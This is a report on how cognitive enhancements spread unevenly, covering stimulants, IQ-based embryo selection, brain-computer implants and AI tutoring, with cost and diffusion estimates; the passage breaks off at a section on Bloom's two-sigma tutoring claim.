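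Evidence from grades also suggests that any gains are small. Arria and colleagues followed 898 American undergraduates without an ADHD diagnosis. HECAOD's *Do college students improve their grades by using prescription stimulants nonmedically* reports that students who misused stimulants showed no increase in their grade average, though the drugs might have prevented a fall. Such an effect is plausible, because students may take stimulants when they are already struggling. Users also tend to skip more classes, and Arria told Times Higher Education, in *‘Study drugs’ fail to help students boost grades*, that their lower marks were linked to heavy drinking and marijuana. A study like this cannot separate the drug's effect from the habits of the people who take it, but it would probably have detected a large benefit.

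None of these studies measured wages. A few hours of better recall is not a permanent rise in general intelligence, so it would be a mistake to predict a raise of 6 to 11 percent by multiplying 3 IQ points by the estimated 2.1 to 3.6 percent more income associated with each point. The knapsack results also give no reason to expect a raise in jobs that involve solving complicated problems. People who work long night shifts have more reason to expect some benefit, since the drugs work best at keeping people awake.

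An arms race could still happen if people merely believed the drugs worked. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a stark gap between people's high expectations of these drugs and their actual effects. So far, though, most American students have not taken the drugs for cognitive enhancement, and misuse among young adults is falling.

Stimulants seem even less likely to help a small group take power. A rich person cannot buy a much stronger version, and a larger dose may make performance worse. Armies have used stimulants to keep soldiers awake, including amphetamine in the Second World War, but their opponents could obtain the same pills. A drug that keeps a clerk at a dull task for longer adds little to the clerk's bargaining power once AI can do the task, because software already runs continuously.

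### Why a cheap drug still spreads unevenly

Stimulants are old drugs, and many are available as generics. Kay and colleagues put American sales at over $2.2 billion a year and the number of users at 14 million, or roughly $160 per user a year. Most American families can afford that, though it is thousands of times the cost of iodising one child's salt.

The main obstacle to getting these drugs is legal permission. United Nations conventions control amphetamine and methylphenidate internationally, and countries add their own restrictions, which also cover modafinil. People normally need a prescription to get the drugs legally, and to get one for ADHD they have to find a doctor willing to make the diagnosis. Bostrom and Sandberg noted that this favours the well connected.

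Diagnosis is also an imprecise way of deciding who gets stimulants. In the study from which Kay and colleagues took their scans, 7.8 percent of children had a stimulant prescription, and three quarters of those children were boys. Only 43 percent of children who met strict criteria for ADHD had a prescription. About a quarter of the children taking a stimulant did not meet even looser criteria.

Access can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to price. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, American regulators let doctors prescribe stimulants by video to patients they had never met in person, which made the drugs easier to get for people who lived far from a specialist. In October 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a shortage of Adderall, which meant a prescription no longer guaranteed a patient the drug.

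Losing access to a useful medicine is serious for people with ADHD, but uneven access has mattered little for everyone else because stimulants do so little for them. Uneven access would matter more if a company developed a drug that improved the quality of people's thinking and not just their persistence. Unless governments changed the rules, the families who now find it easiest to get a diagnosis would probably get the new drug first.

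## Embryo selection: a costly enhancement that takes a generation

Choosing an embryo affects a child for life, whereas a stimulant wears off within a day. The child can also pass part of the effect on, which is why Mehlman worries most about changes to the germ line. Several American companies now rank embryos by predicted disease risk, and some also predict IQ. The embryos come from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which egg and sperm are joined in a laboratory.

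### How parents choose an embryo

The woman first takes hormones for weeks so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs in a minor operation, and technicians fertilise them in a laboratory. After about five days, the technicians take cells, often only 5 to 10, from the part of each embryo that would become the placenta, and read their DNA. Clinics have long used such samples to look for extra chromosomes and single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis.

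Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, so companies predict it with a polygenic score, which adds up many of these effects. Researchers build the score by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of adults with their cognitive test results, then weighting each variant by how strongly it is associated with higher results. A company can then add up the weights for each embryo and rank the embryos by score. The parents choose one from the ranking, and a doctor transfers it to the womb. If no pregnancy follows, they usually try the next embryo. Selection doesn't change any embryo's DNA, so the parents can only get the best embryo they have already produced.

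### The expected gain

The average gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

15 × R × i(n) / √2

The 15 is the SD of IQ. R is the correlation between the score and IQ, and R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. Multiplying 15 by R gives the spread of predicted IQ across a population. Embryos from one couple have half as much genetic variance as the population, so their spread is smaller by a factor of √2. The last term, i(n), is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in SDs. For ten embryos it is about 1.54.

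If a score explains 10 percent of the variance, R is 0.316, and the best of ten embryos should be about 5 points above the average one (15 × 0.316 × 1.54 / 1.41). The table gives the gain for other numbers of embryos and for better scores.

| Embryos | i(n) | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
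| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos help less and less. Going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain.

Published estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of R. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates what selection might eventually achieve, and its figure of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos corresponds to the last column. No existing score comes close to the R in that column. Karavani and colleagues used the scores available in 2019 and got about 2.5 points. They also found that in real families with many children, the child with the top score for height was usually not the tallest.

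Herasight, a company in North Carolina, claims a gain much larger than 2.5 IQ points. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a July 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the claim as 6 to 9 extra points, with 6 for a couple with five embryos. The post discloses a conflict of interest concerning Herasight. Gains that large would require a genetic score that explains roughly a fifth of the variance in IQ.

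### Whether the scores work within families

A genetic score can predict test results well among unrelated people for reasons that don't help parents choose between embryos. Some variants are more common in well-off families or ethnic groups, whose children do better on tests for social reasons, and the score counts these variants as if they raised intelligence. Two embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so only the direct effects of their genes matter to the choice. Researchers can isolate those effects by checking whether the sibling with the higher score also does better on the test.

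Herasight has checked its score in 4,642 pairs of British siblings. The score's correlation with results on a cognitive test was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 within families, only about an eighth lower. The test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so its results contain a lot of random error, which lowers the measured correlation. After Herasight corrected for this error and added a smaller American sample, the correlation within families was 0.45. The best of ten embryos would gain 5.8 points based on the uncorrected figure and 7.3 based on the corrected one.

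The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents care about a child's ability rather than the score on a 13-question test. But it raises the estimated gain by a quarter, and its size depends on the assumed reliability of the test. Herasight also keeps the exact weights of its score secret, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the result. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis that builds on Karavani's approach, uses an estimate that common variants account for only 14 percent of the variance in IQ within families. That would cap the gain from ten embryos at about 6 points. Herasight's uncorrected score already explains nearly 13 percent, so either it captures almost all the variance that common variants can explain on such tests, or the 14 percent estimate is too low.

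Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, advertises a larger figure, which Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives as a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. Komando (2026) explains in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that this is the difference between the worst embryo and the best, and that no parent would deliberately choose the worst. The best embryo is only about 7 points above the average. Komando also mentions an outside analysis that puts the advantage closer to 5 points.

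### Why most couples would gain less

The formula assumes that the top-ranked embryo becomes a baby, but many transfers fail. Suppose a couple has ten embryos, each with an even chance of leading to a birth, and they work down the ranking until one does. They are in effect choosing among about five embryos that would have succeeded. Their expected gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.7 if the score explains 10 percent of the variance, and from 7.3 to 5.3 if it explains 20 percent. On the same assumptions, a couple who start with five embryos can expect 2 or 3 points.

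The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine warns in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) that many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for ranking them to matter, and that some patients have only one embryo with the right number of chromosomes, which leaves them no choice to make. Parents might also go through extra cycles to get a better score, with the risks that IVF carries.

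Scores also work less well for some families, because most of the DNA in the databases comes from people of European descent. Among American children, Herasight's score kept 89 percent of its strength in Hispanic children, 66 percent in African American children and 59 percent in East Asian children, although the East Asian group was small. Lower prices would not fix this, because companies need more data from the populations they have neglected.

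These gains are averages, and chance differences between siblings are much larger. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, as they usually do, a child chosen for a 5-point gain would have a higher IQ than an unselected sibling about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 under random choice. The effect on a career would be smaller still. In Herasight's British data, a sibling whose score was one SD higher had a family income only 0.10 SD higher. The best of ten embryos has a score about 1.1 SD above average, which would move a person from the 50th percentile of income to about the 54th or 55th. The siblings with higher scores were no happier and no more satisfied with their work.

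Nobody has yet measured the intelligence of children chosen this way. The first baby selected by polygenic score was announced in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten, and *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review of embryo testing, notes that most of the evidence comes from models rather than births. It is reasonable to expect a score that works in adult siblings to work in embryos, but it may be less accurate if these children grow up in a different environment from those adults.

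A small gain in average IQ can look large when expressed as a relative reduction in risk. Raising the average from 100 to 105 would cut the share of children with an IQ below 70 from about 2.3 to 1.0 percent, which more than halves it but spares only 13 children in 1,000. The real benefit would be lower, since rare mutations and birth injuries cause many of these cases. ASRM makes the same point about type 1 diabetes. Selection might lower the risk by 35 percent, but so few people get the disease that the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points.

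### What companies sell, and where

Genomic Prediction and Orchid sold disease scores for embryos before any company sold IQ scores. Nucleus added IQ in June 2025, and Herasight followed the next month. Nucleus charges about $6,000 to rank up to 20 embryos, according to Komando. *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026) reports prices of up to $50,000 across the industry. Sequencing is getting cheap, and GenEmbryomics (2026) put the price at under $500 per embryo genome when it announced a test with Genomic Prediction. Insurers do not cover polygenic scoring.

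For a couple already doing IVF, $6,000 for 5 points is $1,200 a point. A couple who could conceive without help would also have to pay for IVF, which Astral Codex Ten puts at $15,000 in the United States. Their price would be $4,200 a point even if the first cycle worked.

Doctors' organisations mostly oppose commercial polygenic screening of embryos. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) wants the screening confined to supervised research and considers selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ, and recommended that it change its advertisements. Nucleus planned to appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends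 Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026).

Neither body can stop sales, and no American federal law bans them. Britain and Germany limit embryo testing to serious inherited conditions and similar medical grounds, but such laws are hard to apply to data. Nucleus's first embryo service let customers forward raw data from a Genomic Prediction test. A couple in London could in principle send an American company the data from their own clinic, and rich couples can also travel abroad for testing.

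The buyers are IVF patients who can afford the extra fee, and not all of them care most about IQ. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, Metacelsus (2026) describes how he and his wife choose among embryos mainly on health. He gives less weight to heart disease because a boy born in 2027 would probably not develop it until middle age, and treatment should be much better by 2072. Parents who pay for IQ could apply the same discount, since AI may change the value of an extra 5 points long before the child looks for a job.

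Demand might be much larger if IVF were easier. In a press release, Nucleus cites research in which most Americans accepted choosing embryos by genetic scores and four in ten parents said they would use the technology to learn about a future child's cognitive abilities. The company has a commercial interest in such figures, and people can say yes in a survey without having to pay. If four in ten of the parents who now use IVF did pay, their children would account for about 1 percent of American births.

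### How far IVF has spread

The spread of IVF is the best guide to how fast embryo selection could spread, because embryo selection requires IVF. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in 1978. Forty-eight years later, IVF accounts for 2 to 3 percent of American births. By contrast, iodised salt was outselling plain salt in the United States within about six years of its introduction.

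Price explains part of the difference. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2000 to around $100, but the cost of IVF has barely changed in 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten. IVF needs doctors, embryologists and an operating room for each patient, while sequencing relies on machines that improve the way computers do.

Israel funds IVF for women up to the age of 45 until they have two children. It has long had one of the highest rates of IVF cycles per head in the world, though funding may not fully explain this, since Israelis also tend to want larger families than Americans do. Yet only about 5 percent of Israeli babies are conceived through IVF. Even when it is free, IVF requires weeks of hormones and an operation, and most couples can conceive without either.

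That could change if parents came to see selection as necessary. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that companies like Herasight push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Astral Codex Ten favours the technology but also raises a concern about the 98 percent who would have to take up IVF to keep up. The physical burden of such an arms race would fall mostly on women. For now, a gain of a few points seems too small to start one, though parents have spent a lot on school places for smaller gains.

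### The effect on a whole society

Embryo selection's effect on a country's average IQ is the share of births that involve selection multiplied by the average gain per child. IVF accounts for about 2.5% of American births. If every couple who used it also selected for IQ, and their children gained 5 points, which is a generous assumption, the average for children born each year would rise by about 0.13 points. Feyrer and colleagues estimate that iodised salt raised the American average by nearly 4 points, about thirty times as much.

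The gain would take decades to reach the adult population. If selection at this rate began in 2027, no selected child would turn 20 until 2047. By 2057, about a sixth of adults would have been born since selection began, and the average adult would score 0.02 points higher. If a government instead paid for selection in half of all births from 2030, and each selected child gained 7 points, which nobody has shown to be possible, the average adult in 2060 would score about 0.6 points higher.

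As with iodine, the proportional effect is larger at the extremes. Raising a group's average IQ by 5 points nearly triples the share of its members above 145. If their parents were otherwise typical, the 2.5 percent of children selected through IVF would make up about 7 percent of people above 145. They would be overrepresented in jobs that need rare ability, but about 93 percent of people above 145 would still come from the rest of the population.

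Many people at the leading AI companies expect AGI within a few years. If it arrived in 2030, a child born from an embryo selected today would be about three. If it arrived ten years later, the child would be at secondary school, not yet directing AI systems or bargaining with an employer. Embryo selection, like iodised salt, therefore works too slowly to keep people needed as advanced AI arrives. It might matter afterwards if people still had a large part in running society.

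### Whether it could create a hereditary elite

D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot buy. The advantage is small so far. Five IQ points is a third of a standard deviation, well within the ordinary differences between siblings and far too little to support Fukuyama's fear for equal rights. Money and connections still give a rich child a more dependable start than an IQ score does.

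The usual reply is that the gains add up over generations. Each parent passes on half of their genes, so if two people who each gained 5 points have a child together, the child starts 5 points up and can gain another 5 by selection. Four generations of this would produce a lead of 20 points. If the first generation were born in 2027 and generations were 30 years apart, the first child with that lead would be born in about 2117.

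The lead also depends on whom people marry. If selected people always have children with unselected ones, half the inherited advantage is lost each generation. The second generation is then 7.5 points ahead instead of 10, and the lead never passes 10, even if the family selects embryos in every generation. To build a larger lead with today's technology, a genobility would have to marry within itself for a century, as some aristocracies have tried to do.

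Better technology is a stronger reason for concern than patience. Scores should improve as databases grow. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points using common variants. Parents could also choose from more embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly considers in vitro gametogenesis (growing eggs or sperm from other cells) a priority. It could supply hundreds of embryos and spare women the hormones and operation needed to retrieve eggs. With a thousand embryos and a score that explained 20 percent of the variance, the table gives a gain of about 15 points. Some advocates want germline engineering with much larger effects as a way to make AI safe.

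Improvements on this scale could start Sparrow's rat race. A family that paid for 5 points in 2027 might see a neighbour pay less for 15 in 2040, so both early buyers and people who never bought anything would suffer.

The same advances could make selection more equal. Once a good score exists, running it on another embryo costs almost nothing, and a few groups already publish free scores, though Astral Codex Ten rates them much worse than the companies' own. Compulsory licences would do little to close that gap, because the companies keep their weights and data secret. Governments could do more by funding larger and more varied databases with open scores. They would also have to pay for IVF, or whatever replaces it, before families who aren't already clinic patients could use the scores.

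## Brain implants: what they do and who receives them

An implant could in principle make an adult more capable within months, without the wait for a child to grow up. A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. So far, surgeons have implanted BCIs almost only in people who cannot move or speak because of an injury or disease.

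### How an implant turns brain activity into actions

When someone tries to move a hand, nerve cells in the motor cortex fire in a pattern that depends on the movement. The pattern still appears if a damaged spinal cord stops the signal from reaching the hand. An implant's electrodes pick up the tiny changes in voltage, and a chip amplifies them and sends them to a computer. A program called a decoder then works out which movement the person is attempting. It is trained on practice sessions in which the person tries to make particular movements on request. The computer can then move a cursor, type a letter or close a robotic glove.

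Speech implants work in much the same way, because talking is also movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. As he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a synthetic copy of his old voice can read them out. He still has to put an idea into words and try to say them.

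Devices differ mainly in how close the electrodes sit to the nerve cells. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the cortex. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes, which can detect the firing of individual cells. The Chinese device NEO, made by Neuracle in Shanghai, has only eight, according to BCI Intel's *Neuracle Medical Technology*. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that they rest on the dura, the tough outer membrane around the brain. From there, each electrode picks up the blurred activity of very many cells. This signal is enough to tell whether the user wants to grasp something, but it contains far too little detail to decode a sentence.

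NEO has the advantage of not piercing the brain. Neuralink's threads can slip out of place, and in its first patient only 10 to 15 percent of the electrodes kept working. In the second, 39 percent worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Both patients could still control a cursor. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* describes steps the company took to keep the threads in place.

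### Approvals and patients by the end of 2026

China's medical regulator approved NEO on 13 March 2026, making it the first implanted BCI that doctors anywhere could prescribe outside a trial. Huashan Hospital in Shanghai carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July, on a man who had lost the use of his hands in a car accident ten years earlier. He can now pick up objects and pour water using the glove. By 5 December, surgeons had completed 14 commercial NEO operations. About 120 people in China had lived with some kind of implanted BCI for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum*.

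Neuracle tested NEO on 32 patients before approval. After three months, all of them could grasp better with the glove, and 69 percent had also improved by at least 6 points without it on a standard 57-point test of arm and hand function, according to 虎嗅网's *全球首例！中国脑机接口落地，370万名脊髓损伤患者迎来新希望* (2026). After a year, 81 percent showed significant improvement without the glove. Perhaps repeated attempts to move, followed by actual movement, strengthen the surviving nerve connections. But patients also need six hours of rehabilitation a day for over a month, so the training may explain some of the improvement. Comparing them with people who trained just as hard without an implant would show how much.

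No implanted BCI is on general sale in the United States. In November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start LINK, its first pivotal trial, the stage meant to supply the main evidence for approval. People with ALS may be eligible. More than 30 people had already received Neuralink's implant in earlier studies, but the company has not announced how many people will join LINK or when it will end, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

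Other companies are at earlier stages. Paradromics, in Texas, announced in September that its first participant had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone. In China, NeuroXess has developed electrodes that lie under the dura but do not enter the brain. Its device won a place in a fast-track review in July (Qi, 2026, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*).

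### How fast and accurate the devices are

Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. On a grid of N squares, each correct click counts as log₂(N − 1) bits, and each wrong click cancels a correct one. With 36 squares, a correct click is worth about 5.1 bits, so someone who makes 34 correct clicks a minute and no wrong ones scores 2.9 bits per second.

That is about the score of Card and colleagues' participant, whose electrodes were in an area better suited to speech. The best of three people in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second. Neuralink reports that several of its users have passed the 8 to 10 bits per second it gives for able-bodied people using a mouse, and one exceeded 10 within a week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The company's own figures suggest that its best users now roughly match able-bodied people using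 a mouse.

Paradromics advertises a data rate of over 200 bits per second for its brain implant, but it got that figure by playing tones to sheep and decoding the tones from their brain activity. The test measures how much information the electrodes can capture, which may be far more than a person could deliberately send.

Speech implants make more errors when people use them faster. Card and colleagues' participant was most accurate when he tried to say the words aloud, but mouthing them silently was faster and he found it less tiring. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who typed by attempting finger movements. In 2023, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached a higher speed with electrodes on the brain's surface, but about a quarter of the words were wrong.

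| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech aloud, copying sentences | 31 | Under 1% |
| Attempted speech, silent, copying sentences | 50 | 3.5% |
| Attempted finger typing, best speed | 22 | 1.6% |
| Surface electrodes, 2023 | 78 | About 25% |

At home, where he chose his own words, the man with ALS averaged 56 words per minute over nearly two million words. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words per minute. He rated 92 percent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself.

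### Whether any implant has enhanced a healthy person

No brain implant has raised a healthy person's cognition, and researchers have not really tried to do this in published studies. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found 15 studies of implants in the cortex covering 29 cases, and none of the patients had functional movement in their arms or legs. These devices let patients do things that a healthy person can already do by talking or using a mouse.

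Experiments on memory come closer to enhancement. In 2018, Ezzyat and colleagues studied 25 people with epilepsy who had temporary electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A computer predicted from brain activity when a person was about to fail to memorise a word, and stimulated the brain at that moment. This raised the chance of recalling the word later by about 15 percent. Epilepsy often damages memory, though, so the technique may do less for people whose memory already works well.

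According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore enhancement only after its implants have proved consistently safe in patients. Musk's claim that implants will let people keep up with AI therefore depends on devices that nobody has built yet.

Existing implants make a large difference to people with severe paralysis. Card and colleagues' participant could barely make himself understood without his. With it, he kept a full-time job, and he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, although his carers had to spend about 20 minutes each day connecting the equipment. Implants therefore currently narrow the gap in abilities between people, because all the benefit goes to those who start far behind.

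### Who can get an implant, and who pays

China has more than 3.7 million people with spinal cord injuries, but NEO is only for those with injuries in the neck who cannot grasp objects. They must also be adults roughly below retirement age, have been stable for at least six months and have a working motor cortex. Demand for BCIs of all kinds already exceeds what hospitals can offer. Beijing Tiantan Hospital had assessed more than 1,600 people by the end of 2025, and only about 10 percent qualified for a study, according to ifeng's *脑机接口进医保，医院门诊挤满了想试一试的人* (2026).

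The device and operation together cost hundreds of thousands of yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股，如何让3000万患者用得起才是关键* (2026). Surgery seems to be a small part of this, since Hubei province set an official fee of 6,552 yuan (about $925) for implanting a BCI, according to jeffxiong's *Mind's New Voice*. The hardware is much harder to make affordable, and Neuracle lost 230 million yuan in 2025, before it had earned any money from implants.

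A city-backed insurance scheme in Shanghai refunds 30 percent of eligible device costs, up to 150,000 yuan a year, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Hospital Performs World’s First Commercial BCI Implant Surgery Using Homegrown Device*. If the eligible costs were 300,000 yuan, the scheme would pay 90,000 and the patient would pay 210,000, about five times the average Chinese person's yearly disposable income. In June, Guangdong moved to include BCIs in public health insurance, which could help more people if it covers expensive implants.

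Americans in Neuralink's trials get the implant free. If the FDA approves it, many patients will depend on Medicare, the public health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Those with ALS can join as soon as their disability benefits begin, while most other disabled people wait two years. In 2024 Medicare set up a faster process for deciding whether to cover important new devices, but it planned to accept only about five a year. Medicare pays for treating illness and injury, so a healthy person who wanted an enhancing implant would have to pay the whole price. Jeffxiong estimates $40,000 to $50,000 for Neuralink's implant, though nobody knows what the company will charge.

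More money would not immediately produce more operations, because each hospital needs neurosurgeons, rehabilitation staff and engineers who can adjust the decoder to the patient. Manufacturing may grow faster than hospitals' capacity to implant the devices. NeuroXess says its new factory will be able to make tens of thousands of devices a year, about a thousand times the number of NEO operations in the first five months.

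Doctors also know little about how these devices will age. In *脑机接口保险，从定制到普惠还有多远* (2026), the health-law professor Deng Yong writes that data on risks three to ten years after surgery barely exist, which makes it hard for insurers to set a price. A manufacturer may also stop supporting its implants, as the American company Second Sight did with its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair. Someone whose job depended on an implant would be similarly exposed to decisions by the company that ran its software.

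### Four decades of cochlear implants

The cochlear implant is the closest precedent for how a BCI might spread. It turns sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the hearing nerve, and like a BCI it requires surgery, external equipment and months of practice. The FDA approved the first one for adults in 1984. The number implanted worldwide reached a million only around 2022, as the hearing researcher Fan-Gang Zeng noted that year. Roughly 30 million people have profound or complete hearing loss, so at most about 3 percent of them have an implant.

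In rich countries, deaf children who could benefit from a cochlear implant are much more likely to have one than adults are. In Flanders, where doctors test babies' hearing soon after birth, about nine in ten of these children have an implant. In the United States, about half of the children who could benefit have one, but only 5 to 10 percent of the adults do. Cost cannot explain all of the gap, because American insurers usually cover most of the bill, which can reach $50,000 to $100,000 with surgery and follow-up. Many adults lose their hearing slowly, and their doctors never refer them for an assessment.

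The share is probably below 1 percent in many poor countries, though they rarely publish reliable figures. The device can cost several years' income, and a family may live hundreds of miles from anyone who can fit or adjust it. Governments can lower the price by buying in bulk. China's national purchase cut it from more than 200,000 yuan to about 50,000 in 2025, four decades after American patients could first buy the device.

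According to Zeng, the ability of people with one cochlear implant to understand speech in a quiet room has barely changed since the early 1990s. People with normal hearing don't want an implant, because it gives worse sound than a healthy ear. An implant can therefore succeed as a treatment for forty years without becoming an enhancement.

### What UNESCO asks governments to do

In November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers implants as well as wearable devices such as headbands that measure brain activity. A summary published by UNESCO's British, Canadian and German commissions lists several provisions that bear on unequal access:

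- Governments should make the benefits of neurotechnology available to everyone, regardless of income or where they live.
- Their rules on enhancement should not worsen social inequality.
- Healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance.
- Workers must be free to refuse it, and to stop using it later.

According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the Recommendation also says governments should ban direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement, as well as any enhancement that undermines equal opportunity. It says they should decide which uses are acceptable, which need strict conditions and which to forbid.

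None of this is legally binding. The Recommendation could still influence later laws, but it includes nothing like the compulsory licences that Buchanan, Cole and Keohane proposed to speed up access.

The ban on pressure would also be hard to enforce when the pressure comes from customers, like the passengers in Bostrom and Sandberg's airline example. If equal opportunity meant that a useful implant could go on sale only once everyone could get it, the early sales that might lower its price would never happen. A government serious about both aims would probably have to buy the first implants itself and allocate them by need or lottery.

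### How long an enhancing implant would take to spread

Suppose a company develops a safe implant that clearly improves healthy people's thinking, and the FDA approves it in 2032. That assumption is generous, because Neuralink needed almost three years to get from its first patient to permission for a pivotal trial, and regulators would probably want longer-term safety data before letting surgeons operate on healthy brains.

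Suppose also that American surgeons implant 1,000 devices in the first year, that the annual number doubles every year until it reaches a ceiling, and that half of all adults, about 135 million people, want one and can pay for it. How long it takes to give them all implants then depends mostly on the ceiling.

| Most operations possible per year | Years to reach half of American adults | Date |
|---|---|---|
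| 250,000 (one a week for each of about 5,000 neurosurgeons) | About 550 | After 2500 |
| 4 million (about as many as American cataract operations) | 45 | 2077 |
| 16 million (mostly automated surgery) | 21 | 2053 |
| No ceiling | 17 | 2049 |

The table assumes that an implant lasts for life. If surgeons had to replace each one after ten years, a ceiling of 4 million operations a year would limit implants to 40 million people at a time, or about 15 percent of adults. Even if implants lasted for life, reaching half of the world's adults would take a century at roughly 30 million operations a year, about the number of cataract operations worldwide.

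Automation could allow many more people to receive implants. Musk said at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would move to high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026. Robots already insert Neuralink's threads, but a hospital still needs people to select patients, open the skull and deal with complications. A device that doctors insert through a blood vessel, like the one the company Synchron is testing, might avoid some of these limits, though current versions capture much less information.

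Even the slower rows are based on much faster growth than cochlear implants had, so forty years or more after approval seems a better guess than twenty for an implant that needs brain surgery. An implant that required no surgery, or one that public insurance covered for everyone, could spread much faster.

Early buyers would have a long head start. On the same assumptions, only 31,000 Americans would have an implant after five years, and about a million, or 0.4 percent of adults, after ten. If the gain were large and the price stayed near $50,000, the first users would probably be wealthy people and staff whose employers paid. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane fear domination during this period, which would last at least a decade even if the number of operations doubled every year.

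## AI tutoring: who learns more and who learns less

An AI tutor requires no surgery, so a school system can give one to every student within a term. Getting students to use it and learn from it is harder. In some trials, students with AI learned much more than students without it. In others, they did better work while they had the tool but worse work after it was taken away.

Good evidence is scarce. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University searched 1,686 papers for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) and found only 52 that could establish cause and effect. They concluded that AI seems better for learning when it explains material or guides practice than when it does students' work for them, though neither use helps consistently. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that almost all of the review's promising uses came with caveats.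 Some published meta-analyses are more favourable, but Sawchuk reports in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (2026) that reviewers found fatal flaws in them.

### How an AI tutor differs from a chatbot that gives answers

An ordinary chatbot usually answers whatever question a student types. An AI tutor often runs on the same model, but its developer has instructed it to hold back the solution, ask what the student has tried and offer one hint at a time. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pupil in Taipei who had to write code to tell whether a number is odd. The tutor asked what the pupil had tried, hinted at using the remainder after division and confirmed that an "if" statement would help. When the pupil asked for the answer outright, the tutor asked again what the pupil had tried.

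A tutor can also choose what a student practises next. Chung and colleagues' software estimated each pupil's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling from their attempts and chat messages, then picked the next problem from four levels of difficulty. They tested it on a five-month Python course at ten high schools. All 770 pupils in the analysis had the same GPT-4o chatbot as a tutor, but half got problems chosen this way while the rest worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Pupils with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Since everyone had the chatbot, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped.

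Students sometimes learn more when an AI tutor gives them the answer than when it withholds it. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Students who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Someone who is completely lost may learn more from a worked solution than from another question.

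### Bloom's two sigma claim

Much of the enthusiasm for AI tutors goes back to a claim about human tutors. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations, or "two sigma", above the average pupil in an ordinary class, which would put the tutored pupil ahead of 98 percent of the class. Bloom challenged researchers to find an affordable way to teach whole classes just as effectively.

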